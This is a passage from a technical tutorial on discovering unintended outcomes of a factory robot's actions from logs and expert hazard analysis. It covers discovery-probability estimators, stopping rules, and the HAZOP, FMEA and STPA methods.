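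For a robot, this knowledge can come from a second sensor or from later entries. A robot that unloads a piece at workstation 2 must have received one, even if its load sensor did not register it. Clocks also need checking, because if two clocks are not synchronised, the log can show a result before its cause.

The engineer should discard an entry only if another record contradicts it, and should keep the discarded entries in case the same "error" returns. Automatically deleting every reading that is impossible under the model would remove the 13:50 jam, because the model did not allow a loaded robot with a stopped belt after that action.

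Sommers and colleagues make up for the missing knowledge by simulating a process with labeled deviations and recording errors. Comparing a search method's results with the labels shows how many deviations it finds and how many it explains correctly. An engineer could run a similar test on the factory floor by holding back a few pieces, covering the load sensor during a few other transfers, and checking whether the procedure classifies each case correctly.

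### The action or an outside force

The engineer decides whether an action caused a discrepancy by asking whether the same change would have happened if the robot had been doing something else. The emergency stop halts the belt whatever the robot is doing, so the 10:40 stop is not an outcome of receive_workpiece. An obstacle at workstation 1 is also an external cause, but it keeps the robot in the corridor only if the robot tries to move to the workstation. Vermaelen and Holvoet therefore list staying in the corridor as an alternative effect of moving.

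How often an event occurs during each action can change whether it counts as an unintended outcome of that action. If people press the emergency stop mostly during transfers, perhaps because pieces stick out dangerously, the stops depend on the transfer and belong on its list.

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) automates part of this reasoning. The paper gives the example of NASA's Opportunity rover, which moved less than expected while crossing a Martian dune in May 2005. Its operators could not observe the ground fully, but they assumed the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape on that basis. The algorithm looks for contradictions between predicted events and observations. It tries to remove each contradiction by adding an event that nobody observed, deleting a predicted event, or assuming a different value for a hidden fact, and it gives priority to the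 explanations that need the fewest changes. It can use only the kinds of events and facts already in its model, so it cannot explain a jam unless the modeller has described jams.

Correlations in a log can also mislead. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz study the dives of an underwater robot and describe a sensor that always fails partway through. The failure correlates with depth, but the more likely cause is a setting that switches the sensor off after a fixed time. Dive records alone may not show which is the cause, because depth and elapsed time increase together, but a long dive in shallow water would separate the two.

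Such experiments are good evidence, though they rarely isolate a single cause. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) added improvements to a robot and examined the runs that changed from failure to success after each addition. When the robot could adjust the position of its base, 15 runs recovered. Eleven had failed because of navigation or base position, but four had failed while handling an object. According to the paper, these numbers should not be read as a one-to-one match between causes and fixes, because a change at one stage of a long task can affect later stages.

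The causes of some outcomes will remain unknown. *Body and Soul* (2026) classified 85 failed runs of a robot as 29 wrong decisions, 50 execution failures and six with indeterminate causes. When the cause is indeterminate, it is safer for the engineer to treat the outcome as an effect of the action. Including an unnecessary outcome makes the planner overly cautious, and including too many may leave it without any policy, but the safety check does not cover a missing outcome.

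### Outcome types

An *outcome type* is a class of discrepancies that the engineer treats as the same unintended outcome. For planning, two discrepancies are of the same type if the same action led to the same values of the state variables. An odd-shaped piece and a badly aligned dock can both leave a piece stuck at the workstation, and one entry covers both for planning. A mechanic needs to know both causes, so the engineer should record them next to the entry.

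Sorting thousands of discrepancies by hand is slow. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, for the first pass. The model receives the robot's images, task and actions, and explains each failure in writing, for example that the robot dropped a pot while carrying it. The method then clusters similar explanations.

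The clusters correspond to causes, so the engineer still has to work out which outcomes each cause can produce. A dropped pot may land on the table, where the robot can pick it up again, or on the floor, where it cannot. These are two outcome types with one cause, and the second may need a new state variable. The engineer should also decide early which outcomes to group as one type, because the search will never seem finished if every slightly different jam counts as a new one.

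### Learning the model from the log

Some programs learn an action model directly from triples of state, action and next state, without the manual steps. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) presents a method for finding a model consistent with every recorded example, but it covers only deterministic actions. No deterministic model fits the six transfers, because they began in the same state and ended in different ones.

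*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) lets an action's effects depend on the circumstances. A learner of this kind could find that the belt stops when the piece is heavy, if the log records the weight. Otherwise, heavy and light pieces start from the same recorded state, and their different results again look like a contradiction.

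Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, let an action have several outcomes with probabilities. They also give every action a *noise* outcome, which absorbs results that are too rare or too complicated to describe, such as all the ways in which a tall stack of blocks can fall over. The learner looks for the rules with the highest score:

score = Σ log P(s′ | s, a) − 0.5 × (number of literals in the rules).

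The sum runs over all examples in the log, and a literal is a single statement such as "load is loaded". A separate outcome therefore has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for the literals that describe it.

Suppose the log contains one jam like the one at 13:50. If the learner treats it as noise, its probability is the probability of noise times a small constant. In a model with 32 states this constant can be at most 1/32, the value used here. If nothing else in the log is unexplained, giving the jam its own outcome raises the sum by ln 32, or about 3.5. The penalty for the one additional literal is 0.5, so the learner adds the outcome. But if noise already covers 20 other odd results, a separate outcome raises the sum by less than 0.1, and the learner continues to treat the jam as noise. A smaller constant would make separate outcomes easier to justify.

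Pasula and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a planner can reasonably ignore sufficiently unlikely events. Ignoring them is not acceptable if one of them can injure someone. An engineer who uses such a learner should go through every example it assigned to noise and list the outcomes by hand. The planner can take the outcomes as a plain set, so it doesn't need the learned probabilities.

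### Near misses and anomaly detection

Suppose a piece hangs over the edge of the belt for a second and then slides into place. The transfer ends as predicted, with the belt on and the robot loaded, so comparing the predicted and actual final states reveals no difference. But with slightly less luck, the piece would have fallen on the floor.

*Anomaly detection* can find such near misses because it flags executions that differ from the rest, for example by taking longer or drawing more current. It can work on sequences of events as well as sensor readings. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) turns the results of alignments into a table of features for a detector.

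The main drawback of anomaly detection is the number of false alarms. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary transfers will raise about 30 false alarms in a month of 3,000 transfers. An outcome with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would occur an average of 0.3 times that month, so there are about 100 false alarms for each real case. One person can watch 30 short videos a month, but a company with a thousand robots would have 30,000. Anomaly detection can also miss an outcome that was already common in the data used to train the detector.

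### Language models as readers

Language models and vision-language models can do some of this reading. *LLM4Log* (2026) reviews many systems that use language models to analyse software logs, including many designed to identify the root cause of a fault. Robots also record video, but detectors that find failures in video need examples of failures, which are scarce.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) address the scarcity of recorded failures by altering recordings of successful runs to turn them into failures. They trained a vision-language model on the altered recordings, and it outperformed earlier detectors on three sets of real-world robot failures that it had not seen in training. Someone must still choose how to alter the runs, so the method gives less assurance about kinds of failure that nobody imagined.

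A detector with a fixed list of failure modes is more seriously limited, because the list omits any outcome that nobody foresaw. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier trained detectors for this reason. Its model decides whether a run failed and then explains the failure in free text, so it could describe an unforeseen failure.

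These models also make mistakes. In *Body and Soul*, a supervising model monitored a robot and intervened when it judged that the robot had stalled. In one apparent false alarm, it instructed the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classify written dive reports. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 multi-step classifications, or 68%, and the researchers settled the other 123 themselves. When the models disagreed about whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o's classification reflected a fault, while Claude's reflected that the dive had achieved its goals anyway. A more capable model would not remove this disagreement, because the question was ambiguous. An engineer searching for unintended outcomes should ask what departed from the plan, whether or not the task succeeded. It is also safer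 to have a model flag entries for a person to examine than to let it delete any.

### What long deployments recorded

Early field studies found that robots failed often. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, collected 44 examples of failure from 13 studies of ground robots for urban search and rescue and military use. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical sources of failure were the control system and the effectors (the parts a robot uses to move or act on its surroundings). Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, covered 15 models of robot, with data from the World Trade Center rescue and two years of regular use of 13 robots. When failures are this frequent, a rare outcome is easy to overlook among the common ones.

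*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on mobile robots used in an office building and a care home. Over four deployments, the robots operated for 104 days and covered 116 kilometres in 43 continuous runs. When a robot could not move on, its software tried a series of remedies, such as waiting and trying again, reversing along its path, or asking a passer-by for help. The table shows the results of these attempts in the two 2015 deployments, which lasted about 62 days in total.

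| Failure | Successful attempts | Unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Something pressed the bumper | 177 | 148 |
| The robot found no valid path | 707 | 993 |
| The robot got stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

Only seven runs ended in those 62 days. A decorator switched off one robot, bugs in the project's own software ended two runs, and faults in other software or hardware ended four. A log of ended runs would contain these seven events and none of the trouble with carpets. The table can overcount failures, because it counts attempts and a robot may have made many attempts at the same obstacle. An engineer would have to link those attempts before counting failures.

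Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed 445 dives by the underwater robot Sentry, part of a more recent record covering about 5,400 hours and 12,000 kilometres. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives, but the robot still completed its mission on 168 of these and aborted the other 24. Hardware, software, the environment and human mistakes all contributed, and none accounted for a majority of the failures.

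On one completed dive, a methane sensor on the outside of the robot created so much drag that the robot drifted off its planned lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. The operators limited the speed on later dives. If the team had written reports only for aborted missions, it would have missed this outcome and most of the others. But the reports contain only what an operator noticed and considered worth writing down.

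### Retries, restarts and missing counts

Automatic retries hide deviations when the log has one entry per task. Under its policy, the factory robot tries again after a piece gets stuck. If the second attempt works, a task-level log records the successful transfer but not the stuck piece.

*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a test in which a robot repeats a task, typically for an hour, and researchers record an intervention only when the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. This is a reasonable way to measure how long a robot can work without help, but it does not count cases where the robot drops an object and picks it up again within the limit.

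People also hide deviations, especially when little is at stake. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small humanoid robots that answered questions at the front desk of a university building for about a month. After a few weeks, a rare defect in their gesture software began to recur. The team only had to discard some data after a failure, and this low risk made the staff more inclined to step in than to look for the cause. An engineer would need the discarded data to find the defect.

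Systems that learn from their own experience may also leave failures out of the records they keep. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains up to 96 robots on a shared record of their work. Operators label every run as a success or a failure, so the number of runs is known. The training memory keeps only the successes, and the system uses each failed run temporarily to find similar successful ones. An engineer searching for unintended outcomes would have to store the failed runs separately. The engineer would also need to review the successful runs, because one label per run does not show whether the robot made a mistake and corrected it.

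Many logs record failures but not how many times each action was executed. This omission is the most common and the easiest to correct. A list of two jams looks the same whether they occurred in 300 transfers, which suggests a badly designed conveyor, or in 300,000, which may mean only that two pieces were unusual. Hawes and colleagues avoided this problem for navigation by recording the duration and success of every trip between neighbouring points on the robot's map. The factory robot needs only a counter for each combination of action, starting state and software version. Without these counts, the engineer also has no basis for deciding how much longer to run the system.

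## Deciding how long to run the system

Vermaelen and Holvoet advise running the system for an extended period but do not say how long. Professional testers often have no better guidance. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose testing tool helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. An engineer with a good log can do better by counting the outcome types that have occurred only once, because that count indicates how often new ones will appear.

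### Waiting for an outcome of a given rate

If an outcome has probability p in each execution, the chance that it occurs at least once in n executions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to the factory robot.

| Rate of the outcome | 3,000 transfers (one month) | 20,000 transfers (200 days) | 100,000 transfers (2.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 86% | over 99.9% |
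| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 18% | 63% |

Running the system for 1/p executions gives only a 63% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs at rate p. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 3/p executions. Seeing all of several rare outcomes takes longer. If ten different outcomes each have a rate of 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 transfers give a 95% chance of seeing any particular one but only a 60% chance of seeing all ten. A 95% chance of seeing all ten takes about 53,000 transfers.

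To plan a run, the engineer picks the lowest rate p worth catching and plans for at least 3/p executions. But the engineer can't tell from this formula whether any such outcomes exist. After 200 days, a list of 14 outcome types could be complete or missing dozens.

### The chance of something new

The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next execution shows an outcome type not seen before. It equals the sum of the rates of all the types that have not yet occurred. Estimating it looks hopeless, since nobody knows what those types are, but Alan Turing found a simple method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

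discovery probability ≈ f1/n,

where f1 is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, called *singletons*, and n is the number of executions.

Suppose the robot's log contains 20,000 transfers and 14 types of unintended outcome. Six types occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other five occurred more often. A transfer's outcome would be new to someone who had seen only the other 19,999 transfers if its type occurred just once in the log. This is true of six transfers, so the estimated chance that the next transfer produces a new type is 6/20,000 = 0.0003. At about 100 transfers a day, that is one new type about every 33 days.

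The rate of each of the six singletons is uncertain by a factor of more than 200, as the earlier calculation for a single blockage showed. The discovery probability is easier to estimate because it is the total for all missing types. The engineer doesn't need to know how much each type contributes, and the estimate uses six events instead of one. Its standard error is roughly √(f1 + 2·f2)/n, where f2 is the number of types that occurred twice. In the example this is √12/20,000, or 0.00017, which gives a rough 95% upper limit of 0.0006. The true value could therefore be twice the estimate but is unlikely to be ten times as high.

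Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out how far f1/n is off on average. The expected discovery probability is an alternating sum,

f1/n − f2/C(n, 2) + f3/C(n, 3) − …,

plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as n grows. Here each f stands for its expected value, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k executions out of n. The Good-Turing estimate is the first term. In the example the second term is about 0.000000015, so nearly all the error comes from chance.

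Using every term would remove almost all the bias, but the estimate would vary too much to be useful. Lee and Böhme instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters formulas and keeps the best ones, to search for estimators with a smaller squared error. The estimators it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error, which makes a typical error about 11% smaller. They beat Good-Turing in over 96% of runs with at least as many samples as classes. For the robot, another 200 days of transfers would reduce the typical error by about half.

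### How many types are missing

A discovery probability of 0.0003 could come from six missing types with a rate of 1 in 20,000 each, or from 300 types with a rate of one in a million. No log of this size can rule out the 300. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed a lower bound on the number of missing types:

f0 ≥ f1²/(2·f2).

Six types occurred once and three occurred twice, so the bound is 36/6 = 6. At least six types are probably still missing, for a total of at least 20.

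To derive the bound, let λ be the expected number of times a type occurs in a log of this length. For a rare type, the chances of it occurring zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all types gives the expected values of f0, f1 and f2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives f1² ≤ 2·f0·f2 for these values. The two sides are equal if all the rare types have the same rate. If the rates differ, more than six types are missing.

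Statisticians have also derived formulas that predict what a longer run will find. In the example, another 20,000 transfers should reveal about four of the six missing types and lower the discovery probability to about 0.00011. These predictions are optimistic because they treat the lower bound on the number of missing types as the actual number, but they are still useful as a check. If the next 200 days bring ten new types instead of four, something is wrong with the assumptions. Ecologists, who use the same formulas to predict new species in longer surveys, usually extrapolate to no more than twice the size of the existing sample.

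### Böhme's test on software

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimators from ecology to software testing. A *fuzzer* is a tool that tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and the path the input takes through the program as the animal's species.

Stopping when nothing new has appeared for a while is unreliable, because the time since the last discovery can change abruptly. In a test of an image library, the time since the last new path often changed by a factor of up to 10,000 in less than a minute. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest new path only 31 seconds earlier. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier. It fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours, with 447 singletons, to 0.8 in a million after 24 hours, with 95. At the later rate, the fuzzer would need about 15 minutes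 to find the next path.

In the main experiment, Böhme ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six widely used programs, for 100 hours each time. The discovery probabilities were of the same order of magnitude across the ten runs on one program, but differed by a factor of 1,000 or more between programs. An engineer should therefore not assume that a running time long enough for one machine will be long enough for another.

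Chao's estimator was a useful measure of progress for most of the programs. For a library that reads JSON files, it estimated that the search was 98.7% complete after six hours, and another 42 hours added only 45 paths to the 2,612 already found. It underestimated the total for libxml2, a library for XML files. After 48 hours the fuzzer had found 6,672 paths, an estimated 67% of a total of about 9,900. When Böhme extended these runs to 800 hours, they found 10,846 paths on average.

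A weakness of the experiment is that nobody knew the true number of paths. Böhme judged the early estimates of the total against the same estimator's value after 100 hours. Agreement means that the estimate had settled, but possibly on the wrong number.

In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs on 32 programs and found no sign of a final plateau in 31 of them. In 22 programs, each tenfold increase in running time produced roughly the same number of new branches (points where a program can go one way or another). The researchers also tried seven estimators of the total number of branches, and longer runs found more than any of them predicted. The percentage of types found is therefore a poor basis for stopping. The discovery probability is a better one because it does not require knowing the total.

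### A stopping rule

The engineer first decides how often a new type may appear in service. If one every 100 days is tolerable, for example, the tolerated discovery probability is 0.0001. For software that volunteers test before its release, *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes testing until f1/n falls below the tolerated risk.

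f1/n, which they call a conservative upper bound, is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, f1/n averaged 0.293 and the true discovery probability averaged 0.277. But f1/n was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. Someone who stops as soon as f1/n falls to the limit may therefore have about an even chance of stopping too early.

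It is safer to wait until the upper limit of the estimate is low enough. If the robot's rare types all have similar rates, f1/n should fall below 0.0001 after about 42,000 total transfers (14 months), and its rough 95% upper limit should do so after about 67,000 (22 months). The engineer should also fix the review dates in advance, because the estimate varies by chance and someone who checks it every day will tend to stop when it happens to be low.

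A log without singletons gives an estimate of zero, which is too low if any outcome is still missing. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) replaces a singleton count of zero with one, which gives an estimate of 0.00005 for 20,000 transfers.

Another proposed signal is the point at which the number of types seen once (f1) has fallen to the number seen twice (f2). *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test whether estimates of the total become reliable at this point, partly on artificial programs whose true total is known, but reports no results. Even if the signal works, it is not enough alone for a robot, because f1 can equal f2 at very different discovery probabilities. If both are 3, the discovery probability is 0.003 after 1,000 transfers but 0.00003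 after 100,000.

### Outcomes that come in clusters

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that executions are independent. Suppose a supplier delivers one batch of pieces with a rough edge, and they jam the belt in a new way eight times in an afternoon. The cause occurred once, but the log has eight occurrences of this type of jam, so the type doesn't count as a singleton. If every new type appeared in a cluster like this, f1 would stay at zero even though each bad batch brought a new type.

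The remedy is to count in larger units. Suppose that three of the 14 types occurred several times each, but always on a single day. Then nine types, including the six singletons, each occurred on only one day. If these were nine different days out of 200, the chance of seeing a new type tomorrow is about 9/200, or one new type every 22 days instead of every 33. The unit should match the length of a batch, so if batches last a week, the engineer should count weeks.

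Böhme recommends checking for dependence with the *turning point test*, which counts how often a series switches between rising and falling. In a series of independent values, about two-thirds of the points are turns. If the robot's average motor current over 50 successive weeks has far fewer than 32 turns, neighbouring weeks resemble each other. The test easily misses a slow trend, such as one caused by a wearing belt, so the engineer should also plot the series.

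Clusters can also make the estimate too high. A power dip during one transfer might stop the belt, reset the load sensor and lose the robot's position. Counting types gives three singletons for this one event. Lee and Böhme illustrate the problem with an invented program whose hundredth run enters a long, rarely used section of code and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs with at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

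In tests on eight real programs, with 20 runs each, the corrected estimate had a median error one-fifth as large as the original's, and its error in the stopping time was about one-seventh as large. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, while the original had not reached it after 24 hours. An engineer who logs several outcomes per transfer should use the corrected count, since it needs no additional data.

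### A new season

The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose the 20,000 transfers took place between April and October. In winter, pieces arrive cold from the yard, water condenses on them, and one in 500 slides off the belt. This never happens in summer, so the log has no record of it. On the first cold day, the chance that a transfer has an outcome not in the log is at least 0.002, almost seven times the estimate.

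Böhme compares this problem to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Similarly, if a file must begin with a particular code, a fuzzer may try millions of inputs before it finds the code and reaches the parts of the program that depend on it. In one of the ten runs on the image library, the number of paths jumped from about 2,000 to 2,500 at about the 65th hour, after staying level long enough to give an engineer good statistical grounds for stopping.

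No formula can correct for conditions missing from the log. The engineer has to list the conditions that are likely to matter, such as seasons, products and shifts, and run the system under all of them. Even a full year may not be enough, because it includes only one winter, which may be mild.

*Blind-spot mass* can show which conditions need more data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines it as the share of operation that falls in states with fewer than τ recorded examples. With τ = 1, it is the discovery probability applied to operating conditions instead of outcomes. About 95% of operation fell in states with fewer than five examples, both in the paper's data from wearable motion sensors and in its records of 275 hospital admissions.

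That figure depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. In one of the motion datasets, Pal and colleagues first used 14 activities as states. The blind-spot mass rose when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which made 78 states. The 95% comes from an even finer division. They also calculated their figures from observed frequencies instead of the Good-Turing formula, so the figures leave out states that never occurred. The measure is most useful for comparing conditions under the same division of states. If the robot has handled a certain product only four times, the engineer knows to collect more data on that product.

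Repairs and software updates also change the conditions. A fault that stops the robot at workstation 1 hides whatever would have gone wrong at workstation 2. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as valid only for the current version. When the count restarts after a major change, both f1 and n need to go back to zero, because resetting only f1 makes the estimate too low. Using fuzzers that adapt their inputs as they learn, Lee and Böhme tested an estimator that divides the number of singletons since the last change by the number of all executions. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program.

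### Types that are too broad or too narrow

Both estimates depend on how the engineer sorted discrepancies into outcome types. If two of the six singletons are the same jam described differently by two technicians, merging them leaves four singletons and four types that occurred twice. If one of the types that occurred twice is really two different outcomes, splitting it leaves eight singletons and two types that occurred twice.

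| Sorting | f1 | f2 | Discovery probability | Missing types, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two singletons merged | 4 | 4 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| As first recorded | 6 | 3 | 0.0003 | 6 |
| One type split | 8 | 2 | 0.0004 | 16 |

One decision about two log entries can therefore change Chao's bound from 6 to 2 or 16. The discovery probability changes by only a third, which is another reason to base the stopping rule on it. Such decisions are hard even for specialists. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. The engineer should therefore check whether a few plausible changes to the sorting would change the decision to stop.

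The log must also record every repetition of an outcome. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public lists of software defects, because people usually report a defect only once, however many users run into it, so almost every entry looks like a singleton. The same happens in a factory where technicians open a ticket for the first jam of each kind and clear later ones without recording them.

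### Severity

The estimated discovery probability weights each type of outcome only by how often it occurs, so it could be 0.0003 whether the missing outcomes are scratched workpieces or crushed fingers. Even a long search with few recent discoveries can miss the outcome that matters most, because designers usually try hard to make dangerous outcomes rare.

Most discoveries in software are harmless. Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with known bugs, and even their corrected estimate of the discovery probability was on average roughly 40 to 350 times the chance of finding a new bug, because it counted every new piece of code, whether or not it contained a bug. A robot engineer has no comparable ratio to rely on, and the ratio would probably differ between machines.

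Pal and colleagues offer a version of blind-spot mass that multiplies each state's probability by a weight for the harm it could cause. This works for states that someone has already described, but an outcome that nobody has seen or thought of has no weight.

The engineer can estimate the risk of severe outcomes by treating them all as a single class and applying the rule of three, provided the monitoring program would recognise a severe outcome of any kind. For 20,000 transfers without one, the upper limit is 0.00015 per transfer, which at 100 transfers a day is more than five severe outcomes a year. This method is better than applying the Good-Turing estimate to severe outcomes alone, which would give zero if all 14 recorded types were harmless, because there would be no severe singletons.

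## Asking experts what can go wrong

People who know a machine well can name outcomes it has not produced yet. A technician who has worked on conveyors for 20 years may have seen a belt pull in a loose sleeve at another factory, and could warn the engineer before the robot makes its first transfer. Such warnings matter most for severe outcomes, which are usually too rare to appear in a log of realistic length.

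Engineers in other fields have collected such warnings for decades through *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for what could go wrong in a system. Researchers have tested how complete the resulting lists are and found large gaps.

### The interviews

The engineer should ask designers, operators and maintenance staff. Designers know the limits of each part, operators know how people treat the robot on a busy day, and maintenance staff know which jams people clear by hand without recording them. For receive_workpiece, the engineer also needs to ask someone who knows the workstation, because the workpiece passes from one machine to the other.

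Experts can easily overlook problems involving neighbouring systems. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) examined a group of clinics where pharmacists look after patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services as a key problem. Participants in two hazard workshops largely missed it because the diagram they worked from covered only what the clinics controlled.

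Each expert should first work alone. The engineer explains one action at a time, ideally next to the robot, and shows a few ordinary transfers. The engineer describes the action's preconditions, its intended effect and the variables that describe the state. The expert then writes down everything else that could happen. The engineer shows the outcomes already found in the log only after the expert has finished, because people tend to overestimate how complete a list is once they have seen it. Working alone also prevents the most senior person from influencing the others, and it lets the engineer count how many outcomes only one expert named.

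Next, the engineer goes through the actions again with prompts, such as the guide words described below. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists dangers that experts commonly overlook, which make good additional prompts. One is a single event that disables several systems at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. Another is the way people respond to a safety measure. Levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on flood plains, so each flood does more damage. In the factory, people may start standing closer to a robot that has never dropped anything.

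The experts meet only after this. They read each other's lists and add any other outcomes they think of. For each outcome, the engineer asks what the state variables would be afterwards, how the robot could detect the problem, and how the robot or a person would recover from it. An outcome stays on the list, even if it has never happened at that site, unless someone can explain why it is physically impossible.

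### HAZOP and its guide words

A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, is the chemical industry's standard method for finding what can go wrong. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which lists ways to manage risk without probabilities, defines it as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. A team of experts divides the process into parts and states what each part is meant to do. The team then applies a fixed set of *guide words*, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each statement, and asks what deviation each word could describe, what could cause it, and what would follow.

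The method suits planning models because they include the intention of every action, which is its nominal effect. The table below applies the seven usual guide words, and two for timing, to receive_workpiece. The answers are invented. The conveyor variable already has a third value, blocked, which the engineer added after finding a jam in the log.

| Guide word | Possible answer | Conveyor | Load | What the engineer does |
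|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The workstation has no piece ready | on | free | Nothing, since a stuck piece gives the same values |
| More | Two pieces arrive close together | on | misplaced | Adds a value for load and an alternative effect |
| Less | The piece stops halfway and hangs over the edge | on | misplaced | Uses the entry for two pieces |
| As well as | Packaging arrives with the piece and jams the belt | blocked | loaded | Nothing, since the log revealed this outcome |
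| Part of | The piece arrives, but a component has broken off | on | loaded | Asks whether a damaged piece affects later actions |
| Reverse | The belt runs backwards and pushes the piece away | on | free | Nothing, since a stuck piece gives the same values |
| Other than | The piece falls on the floor | on | free | Adds a variable for the floor and an alternative effect |
| Early | The workstation releases the piece before the robot is aligned, and it falls | on | free | Uses the entry for a fallen piece |
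| Late | The piece arrives as the robot stops its belt to go and charge | off | misplaced | Adds an alternative effect to stop_conveyor |

The workshop produced nine answers but only two new alternative effects for receive_workpiece. The action now has five:

- conveyor on, load free, floor clear
- conveyor blocked, load free, floor clear
- conveyor blocked, load loaded, floor clear
- conveyor on, load misplaced, floor clear
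- conveyor on, load free, floor obstructed

The late arrival is also useful, because Vermaelen and Holvoet assume that stop_conveyor never fails.

Adding a third value for load and a new variable for the floor increases the model from 48 states to 144. The robot also needs sensors to recognise the new values, such as a light barrier at the edge of the belt and a camera pointed at the floor. If its sensors cannot distinguish a misplaced piece from a loaded one, the monitoring program will report "loaded" and the robot will leave. The engineer must also give the planner an action that leads out of each new state, such as calling an operator, because Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner produces no policy if any valid state has no path to the goal.

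### FMEA and its scores

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team goes through every component of a system, or every step of a process, and asks how it could fail and what effect the failure would have. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* offers ready-made questions, including how a component could perform an unintended function and what has gone wrong with it in the past.

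FMEA can find problems that the guide words miss. Suppose the robot's load sensor fails to register a piece. The piece has still arrived as intended, so a team applying the guide words to the transfer may see no deviation. If the team uses FMEA to consider how the sensor can fail, it will notice that a second piece could run into the first. The sensor could also report a piece that is not there, and the robot would then drive to workstation 2 empty.

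Most teams then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA. It describes how teams choose a cut-off and treat only the failures that score above it as high-risk.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores is invalid. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. The product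 can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000.

For rare outcomes, the cut-off is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Suppose a crushed hand scores 10 for severity, 1 for probability and 2 for detection, while a scratched workpiece scores 2, 8 and 5. The products are 20 and 80, so a cut-off of 50 drops the crushed hand from the list and keeps the scratch. An engineer using FMEA to look for rare outcomes should keep the whole list and not multiply the scores.

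### STPA and unsafe commands

In HAZOP and FMEA, the team looks for something that deviates or breaks. *System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. A presentation published by the International Council on Systems Engineering gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines once sensors in the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded, the sensors produced a false signal, which the software requirements did not mention. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

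The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. First, the team identifies *losses*, such as an injury, and *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Second, it draws a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Third, it looks for commands that could be unsafe. Fourth, it works out why a controller might give such a command or why a safe command might not take effect.

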